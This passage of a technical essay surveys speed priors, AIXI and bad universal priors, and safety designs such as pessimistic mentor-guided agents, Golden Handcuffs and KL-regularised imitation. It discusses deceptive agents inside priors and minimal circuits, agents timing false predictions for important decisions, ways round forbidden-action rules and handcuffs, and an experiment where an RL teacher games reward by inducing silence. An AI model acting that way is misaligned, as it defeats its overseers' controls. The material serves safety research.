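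Speed priors also give zero probability to any sequence continuing forever. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so the total weight of sequences at least n bits long falls towards zero as n grows. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* applies this to physics. If Schmidhuber's prior describes how universes come about, ours has at most a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next phase of the schedule, which takes about twice as much computation.

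### Cut-off induction and AIXItl

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves an error bound for a predictor that gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length and stops any that use too much time or memory. Short programs still have an advantage, because there are more ways to pad them to that length. For any program $\mu^*$ within the limits, the predictor's total expected log loss is at most that of $\mu^*$ plus the length of $\mu^*$ in bits.

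This guarantee no longer depends on the process that generated the data, which may be too slow to include. It is useful only if some fast program predicts the data well. Bushnaq observes that people often find such programs but doesn't know why they exist. The choice of machine matters a little more than before, since a program that takes t steps on one machine may take about $t \log t$ on another.

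People sometimes confuse this method with AIXItl, a time-limited agent that Hutter described in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. AIXItl limits policies, the programs that choose actions, rather than hypotheses about the world. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward. AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the policies that it can prove never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, it runs those within its length limit $l$ and time limit $t$, then follows the one with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes about $2^l \times t$ steps.

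Hutter limited policies for a practical reason. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he first considers an agent that plans with a cut-off mixture of hypotheses. He can show that it matches other agents that plan by brute force, but a chess program that examines every line of play plays very poorly if it has to move in a reasonable time. A policy can use any method of planning and can save its work from one cycle to the next.

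The ratings in AIXItl refer to expected reward under the ordinary universal prior, which doesn't charge for running time. AIXItl therefore limits how long the agent can compute, but it doesn't change which worlds the prior favours.

### Shortcuts instead of laws

The logarithmic charge is small for a world with classical laws. If a simulation divided the observable universe into cubic millimetres and updated each one every microsecond, it would make about $2^{377}$ updates. At one step per update, this would add about 377 bits to Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws and starting conditions. Even at the Planck scale, the smallest that physicists usually consider, the charge would be about 817 bits.

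Quantum mechanics takes far longer to simulate. An exact description of n two-state particles generally requires $2^n$ numbers, so with the best known general methods the logarithm of the running time grows in proportion to n. A drop of water has more than $10^{21}$ atoms. The running-time penalty for simulating it exactly would exceed the roughly $10^{13}$ bits needed to store a terabyte of camera data in full.

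A prior that heavily penalises running time favours programs that approximate the laws of physics, and these may be much longer than the laws. In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger considers this a serious weakness. The equation for the standard model fits on a page, and physicists see no sign that nature works by the approximations they use to calculate its consequences. Such a prior would therefore have done badly at predicting modern physics.

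Hubinger also gives the example of spheres bouncing in a box. If the spheres in the data collide only with their neighbours, a program can run faster by checking only neighbouring pairs, but it will make mistakes once the spheres mix.

How likely this is depends on the size of the penalty for running time. A set of 1,000 spheres has 499,500 pairs, but only 5,000 pairs of neighbours if each sphere has ten. Checking only the neighbours is about 100 times faster. Under the logarithmic rule that saves less than 7 bits, so the shortcut is favoured only if it lengthens the program by less than that. A steeper penalty would favour the shortcut more strongly, and a prior based only on speed would favour a table of memorised answers.

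Approximations can be useful, and most sciences outside particle physics work by finding them. Hubinger suggests that a speed prior may suit living things, since evolution favours saving energy and therefore computation. But a speed prior counts all the approximations needed to apply a theory, which scientists usually leave out when they judge the theory by the simplicity of its laws.

### What an observer with limited time can learn

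Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much of the structure in data an observer with limited time can use. Among all probabilistic models P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

$$\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where X is the data. The first term is the length of the model, which they call epiplexity. The second is the expected log loss that remains, which they call time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short model describes them as well as possible.

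In the Game of Life, an observer with enough time can apply the rules to every cell. An observer with less time does better by learning which objects appear, such as gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid), and how they move and collide. The best model for this second observer can therefore contain more information than the program that produced the data.

This differs from Levin's measure on the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short, fast program that stretches a secret seed into a much longer string. Suppose the seed has 1,000 bits and the output has a million. The output's Kt is little more than 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator, because a program that contains the seed can print the output quickly. But if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time observer without the seed can predict the output noticeably better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues prove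 that the output's time-bounded entropy is then close to a million bits, while its epiplexity is close to a constant.

$S_{Kt}$ would predict nearly all of this string after losing little more than 1,000 bits, since it includes the program with the right seed. It penalises that program for its running time but not for the time needed to find it, and trying every seed could take $2^{1000}$ attempts. So a speed prior can still favour hypotheses that run quickly but that no realistic predictor could discover.

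The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Finzi and colleagues prove less about how much structure data can contain. Under a similar assumption, they show only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For real data, they estimate epiplexity from how neural networks improve during training.

### Do simulated agents lose their advantage?

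Charging for running time looks like a natural defence against the malign prior argument, because the agents have to evolve and simulate other worlds before their program can make useful predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that programs without agents might dominate because they can start predicting much sooner.

If the agents need $2^{200}$ steps, the logarithmic rule gives them a penalty of 200 bits. That is far more than the few bits of difference that Cohen and Christiano's estimates depended on. But it is less than the 377 bits for a camera's address, and most of it applies to the agents only once.

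Suppose the slow program in the earlier comparison spends nearly all of its $2^{200}$ steps on preparation, while the fast program's running time grows in proportion to the data. With $2^{30}$ (about a billion) times as much data, the fast program takes $2^{50}$ steps, and its total charge rises from 270 bits to 300, the same as the slow program's. With even more data, the slow program is favoured.

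The agents' own simulations may not add much to the charge either. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that, under suitable conditions, observers inside a program can simulate every computable universe as fast as the original program does, apart from a constant factor. Even a slowdown by a factor of a million would add a penalty of only 20 bits.

Charging for running time could even help the agents, because they can find shortcuts by reasoning. Suppose the laws of a world take 1,000 bits to describe and a fast, accurate approximation takes 10,000. A program that contains the approximation needs all 10,000 bits. Agents who discover the laws can work out the approximation themselves, so their program doesn't need to include it.

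A program without agents could also search for the approximation, but trying every 10,000-bit program would take about $2^{10{,}000}$ runs and save nothing. The program would need a short search method that is much faster than brute force and has no aims of its own. Critics of the malign prior argument expect such methods to exist, since many of the most useful algorithms have short descriptions. One of these critics admitted to having no particular algorithm in mind.

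In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked a related question, whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain an agent with its own aims. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and the number of gates limits how much it can compute. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit could contain such an agent, because a fast program may contain a search for other programs, and the fastest search does not necessarily find the fastest program.

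For example, one search might take 1,000 steps to find a program that runs in 500, and another might take a million steps to find a program that runs in 10. If each program runs only once, the first search and its program take far fewer steps in total. Hubinger expects quick searches to find programs that are short and easy to specify. A program that someone chose for its speed could therefore contain a search that favours short programs, along with any danger that preference brings.

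The formal version assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a policy, and that on at least one task the policy it finds is deceptive. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one and shows that the smallest circuit for the combined task is deceptive too. A commenter noted that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other behaviour. The proof therefore shows that deception carries over from the original tasks to the combined task, but not that deception ever occurs.

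Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the best program directly. A circuit that already contained the best policy would not need to use gates to search for it. Hubinger replied that storing an answer for every task eventually takes more resources than learning. For instance, a method that repeatedly moves downhill is hard to beat at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to be faster than a general search.

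A strict limit on running time can exclude some agents. If evolution in every suitable world takes more than $2^{100}$ steps, a limit of $2^{100}$ steps removes every program that relies on evolution to produce them. But the limit may also exclude a faithful simulation of our universe, and a longer program could describe an agent directly instead of simulating its evolution.

Defenders of cut-off induction point to its error bound, which limits the total loss from deliberately false predictions as well as from honest mistakes. Critics reply that agents could stay within the bound and save their false predictions for important decisions, as they could under M. Agents could also lie about the results of actions that nobody is likely to take, since no observation would expose the lie.

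The critics are right that the bound doesn't exclude such agents. This bound may even allow more false predictions than the bound for M, because it depends on the length of a fast predictor, which can be much longer than the laws of physics. If the shortest adequate one is a million bits long, the bound allows 100,000 false predictions that each add 10 bits of loss.

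## How does the prior shape what a universal agent does?

A predictor's false beliefs get tested because the next bit arrives whatever the predictor expected, and each mistake lowers the weight of the programs that made it. An agent such as AIXI, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that opening a certain door would be disastrous, it leaves the door shut and never sees evidence against the belief.

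AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may not learn what a different policy would have earned. A poor choice of universal machine can therefore make an agent miss most of the reward it could have had, while it adds only a limited number of bits to a predictor's total loss.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs two universal priors that make AIXI misbehave. In both constructions, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

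The first, the indifference prior, is for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. We build a new machine that reads the first m bits of its program as a mask. At step k, if the kth bit of the mask is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. It runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine, which receives only the altered actions. Because the mask bits are coin flips, these actions form a random sequence whatever the agent does.

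Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. Half of the masks leave the first action unchanged and half swap it, so each action has an expected reward of 1/2. The agent can work out the first bit of the mask from its first reward, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2 at the second step too. The same is true at every step up to m. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

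The new machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, and it has no programs of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter consider this unnatural. They also point out that a predictor would have a similar problem, because its usual error bound would exceed m. The trick fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer planned.

### A prior that enforces a habit

The dogmatic prior does far more damage to an agent than to a predictor. We choose any computable policy π, sensible or not. For each environment program, we add a second version that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. Leike and Hutter call this permanent zero "hell". If ξ is the ordinary universal mixture and ρ is the mixture of the versions with hell, the dogmatic prior is

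$$\xi' = \varepsilon\,\xi + (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho,$$

where ε is a small positive number. This is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight. (These are the weights in Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*; the 2015 version differs slightly.)

Suppose ε is 0.01, the agent has two buttons, and π is "always press left". The left button gives a reward of 0.3 each time. The right button would give 1, but the agent has never pressed it. The table shows the average future reward the agent expects from each choice.

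| Choice | Under ξ (weight 0.01) | Under ρ (weight 0.99) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Press right | at most 1 | 0 | at most 0.01 |

The agent presses left and receives 0.3. Both parts of the prior predicted this equally well, so their weights remain 0.01 and 0.99 and would stay there after a billion such presses. The agent never presses right, though doing so once would eliminate every program with hell.

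The general proof uses the same reasoning as the table. The policy π has the same expected value under both parts, while any other action is worth at most ε. So whenever the agent expects more than ε from π, following π is its only optimal choice. It deviates only when it expects almost no reward from π and so has little to lose.

The dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits here. A predictor that used the dogmatic machine would therefore lose at most 7 bits more in total, however long the data, whereas the agent loses 0.7 per step forever.

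Leike and Hutter discuss limiting such bias by requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and another one, though someone would still have to choose that other machine. By their estimates, the requirement would still allow a dogmatic prior for a simple policy, because the ordinary machine's translator only has to describe that machine, π and ε, and a policy π such as "always press left" has a very short description.

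A dogmatic prior can also keep AIXI following a poor policy π in a prediction game that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If π is right about every third bit, AIXI gets an average reward of 1/3 per bit, less than it would get by guessing at random. AIXI does predict well if it cares only about its next reward, because when it is sure that π's next guess is wrong, it has no reward to lose by deviating from π. An agent that looks further ahead would still risk losing the average of 1/3 that it expects from continuing to follow π.

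### When the agent decides it has seen enough

These priors are contrived, and nobody has shown that a prior based on an ordinary programming language would be dogmatic. But Laurent Orseau proved that no choice of machine makes AIXI explore enough to do well in every environment, and Leike's thesis gives a version of the argument.

In one environment, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other starts a detour with no reward. Later detours are longer, so an agent starting one at step t can expect an average future reward of at most 1/t. Suppose AIXI kept taking detours forever. Its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, so before a late detour it would expect almost no reward. But the true environment is deterministic and fits all the data, so its weight never falls below its starting value w, and AIXI always expects at least w/2 from avoiding detours. Avoiding them would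 eventually have the higher expected reward, so AIXI must eventually stop taking detours.

Suppose a second environment is identical up to that point, but a later detour leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has seen the same things in both environments, so it keeps collecting 1/2 and never discovers the larger reward. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Some agents avoid the problem by exploring more. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value tends to zero, which is a form of asymptotic optimality. But an agent with this property must try things that could ruin it permanently. Leike credits Toby Ord with a concise statement of the dilemma, that an agent either gets caught in a trap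 or is not asymptotically optimal. An agent in a trap counts as acting optimally because all its actions are equally bad.

### A prior that blocks every proof

The third bad prior, the Gödel prior, comes from Leike's thesis and targets AIXItl, the time-limited agent that runs only policies it can prove never overestimate their future reward. Suppose its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

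Leike modifies an ordinary universal machine so that at step k, before doing anything else, it spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a reward estimate of 2, even though rewards cannot exceed 1. Assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the modified machine always gives the same output as the original.

A proof that some policy never overestimates its reward would now also prove that the search never succeeds, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never approves any policy, no matter how much time or how many proofs we allow it.

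The altered machine can imitate the original without a translator, and the two priors assign the same weights. AIXItl fails because of how we described the machine. Stronger axioms could prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but they would have their own Gödel prior. Leike recommends a different approximation that avoids proofs. It computes better and better estimates of what a nearly optimal AIXI would do and stops after a fixed amount of computation.

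### What is AIXI best at?

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does on average across all computable environments. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that π can expect in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w_\nu$ is the weight of ν in the universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition when the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

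The same AIXI can score close to zero under a different prior. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to 0 forever. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. We can choose the environment so that AIXI's first action is the one that leads to 0, which puts its score below 0.001.

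The dogmatic prior gives two more results of this kind. Any computable policy, even "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. If we keep the measure fixed but give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy would act differently after some history, there is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other action.

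Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike concluded that no objective and nontrivial optimality result for AIXI remained, and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the prior. Later work has kept the theory with this qualification. *From AGI to ASI* still uses the Legg–Hutter score as its formal measure of intelligence, but describes AIXI as optimal on average under the universal prior, not in every environment. Meulemans and colleagues also accept that a dogmatic prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally.

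Any average over environments needs weights, so changing them unsurprisingly changes the ranking. The 2015 results are more damaging because switching to a machine only a few bits away from the original can reverse the ranking, and experience may never correct it.

### Could a designer use dogma on purpose?

A designer might also use the dogmatic prior to keep an agent acting safely, since it can make one persist in bad behaviour. But the designer would first have to write a program that gives a safe action after every possible history, and anyone who had such a program could run it instead of AIXI.

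A more useful version would forbid some actions and let the agent choose among the rest. The programs with hell would then cut off rewards after the first forbidden action. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the agent obeys as long as some permitted policy has a value above ε. The designer can make ε very small, since $\varepsilon = 2^{-100}$ requires only 100 extra bits.

The threat stops working when the agent expects very little reward from obeying. With ε = 0.01, an agent whose permitted actions are worth only 0.005 may try a forbidden one. Its rewards are most likely to fall this low in an emergency, when the designer would most want it to obey.

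A single accident can also remove the threat. Suppose a faulty motor presses a forbidden button and the agent receives a reward of 1. Every program with hell predicted a reward of 0, so this observation rules them all out and the agent goes back to the ordinary prior.

The designer also needs a complete list of what to forbid, in a form that a program can check. If the list names only the agent's own actions, the agent may get the same result by permitted means, such as persuading someone else to press the button.

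### Pessimism about what has never happened

The universal prior contains threats without anyone adding them. For the true environment μ and any event E that a program can recognise, such as "the agent has just deleted a file", the prior also includes an environment $\mu_E$ that is identical to μ until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. $\mu_E$ starts with a fixed fraction $c_E$ of μ's weight, which is larger if E is easy to describe. The two environments make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before then cannot reduce that fraction.

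$\mu_E$ normally has little effect on AIXI's choices because its weight is small. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose choices can depend heavily on such environments. At each step, the agent keeps enough of its most probable world models to cover a fraction β of the total probability. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. If $\mu_E$ is among them, any action that would cause E has a worst case of 0, so the agent prefers any plan with a positive worst case. If no such plan exists, it asks a mentor to choose.

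The mentor may be a person or a trusted program. Because a pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, it also defers to the mentor when it might learn something. To decide when, it picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs. If the modelled mentor would do better in that world than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action.

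Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that the true rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero. They don't guarantee how quickly either happens.

The safety theorem limits the chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time without the mentor having chosen the action. That chance is at most

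$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true environment. Suppose $c_E$ is 1/1024 and we want the chance to be at most 1 per cent. If the agent already gives the true environment a probability of one half, β has to be within about five millionths of 1. If the true environment instead has a weight of $2^{-16{,}000}$, β has to be within about $2^{-16{,}017}$ of 1, and the agent must guard against an astronomical number of models. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose a long series of actions first, so that the evidence raises the weight of the true environment before the agent takes over.

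The same β gives a guarantee for every sufficiently simple event, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. The mentor doesn't have to recognise a catastrophe, as long as the mentor would never cause one. Cohen and Hutter restrict the theorem to events that a program can check quickly enough, so that the agent's models stay within a time limit.

The agent does not become a copy of the mentor, however pessimistic the agent is. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time. An observer will then sooner or later become 99 per cent sure that the choices are biased, an event that the mentor alone would probably never have caused.

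### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect with a simpler design. Their agent plans as AIXI does, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, for some large L, even though the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little more to gain and a great deal to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

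If the agent gives a probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - pL = 1 - (L+1)p.$$

This reaches −1 when p is 2/(L+1). If L is a million, a chance of one in 500,000 is enough to bring in the mentor.

The agent gives bad outcomes more probability at moments that are easy to describe, for the same reason that M gives a change more probability after $2^{20}$ zeros. When a simple event E has just happened for the first time, a short program can recognise the moment. The hypothesis that everything is normal until E, and that every reward afterwards is −L, still fits everything the agent has observed. Its probability is at least about $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor, where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E.

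Ebtekar and Cohen prove that there is a constant C such that, if

$$L \geq 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the reward-maximising part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so. One occurrence doesn't remove the protection. If L is a million times larger than this minimum, E has to happen about 6,500 times through the mentors' actions before the agent might cause it itself.

This design repairs two weaknesses of a deliberately dogmatic prior. The dogmatic agent breaks its rules when its prospects collapse, whereas this agent hands control to a mentor. A harmless accident also removes only the threats attached to that event, so the threats attached to other new events remain.

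Just as M is extremely slow to become confident that a run of zeros will never end, the agent is slow to become confident that no reward will ever be negative. But it discounts future rewards, so it mainly needs to be confident about the near future, and that confidence grows much faster. Ebtekar and Cohen use this to prove that the expected number of steps at which the safety rule calls a mentor is at most

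$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward and $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of the true environment. For L = 1,000,000, γ = 0.99 and a 16,000-bit environment, the limit is about a trillion steps. The actual number could be much lower.

Mentors also take over at random for short periods, so that the agent can learn from them. In the schedule Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, the chance of starting a period at step t is $t^{-1/3}$, and each period lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With γ = 0.99, mentors would still choose about 70 per cent of the actions around the millionth step and about 26 per cent around the billionth, though their share tends to zero. Over the first T steps, the number of times the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than under the best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. Cohen and Hutter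 gave no such rate, and their safety bound depended on the complexity of the environment.

Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee requires. An event that takes 1,000 bits to recognise needs an L of at least $2^{1000}$, which makes the limit on the number of safety calls useless in practice. The agent is therefore well protected only against catastrophes with very short descriptions, and a test for "humans have lost control" on a machine's sensor data may not have a very short description.

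Ebtekar and Cohen discuss other limitations. The agent isn't computable. It avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve something valuable that none of its mentors could. It might also build a successor without handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The mentors also have to be safe in situations the agent created, not only in those they would have reached themselves.

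### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train language models to maximise a reward while penalising them for departing from a model that imitates people. The penalty is meant to stop the system from doing anything a trusted person wouldn't do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) asked how well this would work with an ideal imitator, a universal predictor that has watched trusted people choose the first k actions.

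The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence, in bits, an observer should expect to gain that the actions come from the agent and not the imitator. The order of the two distributions matters because training ensures that an imitator gives enough probability to what people do, but not that it gives almost none to what they would never do. Suppose the people never lie, but the imitator isn't certain of this and lies 1 per cent of the time. An agent that also lies 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

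The problem is worse in new situations. Every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave has a variant in which they behave identically until some event E and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The variant's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe E, the reward and a search for good actions. If E has never happened, both hypotheses have predicted the past equally well, so the agent's observations have not changed their relative weights.

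If those additions take 100 bits, the imitator assigns a probability of at least $2^{-100}$ to the people becoming reward maximisers after E. An agent can therefore wait for E and then adopt a nearly optimal policy, possibly one that no trusted person would ever follow, for a total penalty of at most 100 bits. The penalty applies only once, so over a million actions it averages at most 0.0001 bits per action.

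More data about the people helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The property of the prior that makes the Golden Handcuffs agent careful therefore makes an agent tied to an imitator less safe, because this agent can treat a simple surprise as permission, where the Golden Handcuffs agent treats it as a possible disaster.

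They looked for a similar effect in a real system, using the open-weight language model Mixtral as the imitator. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over each conversation. With the larger of two limits, 20 nats (about 29 bits), the agent used much of its allowance early and then said nothing for most of the conversation. The student's empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent a steady half of the maximum reward, and staying silent added very little to the divergence. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose.

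The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can use a small allowance of divergence to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It doesn't show that reward maximisation is simple enough for the theorem to matter in practice, because Mixtral is not a universal predictor and silence is itself a simple behaviour. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence rather than the average per word.

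As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator. It considers a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If the true hypothesis is in the set, an action that the person would never take gets zero probability, and requiring the agent to stay close to the imitator is at least as strict as requiring it to stay close to the person. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help.

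The chance of asking tends to zero under the theory's assumptions, but nobody knew how to build a practical version of the method when Cohen and colleagues proposed it. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses. They would not rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without strong reasons to think the models covered every important possibility.
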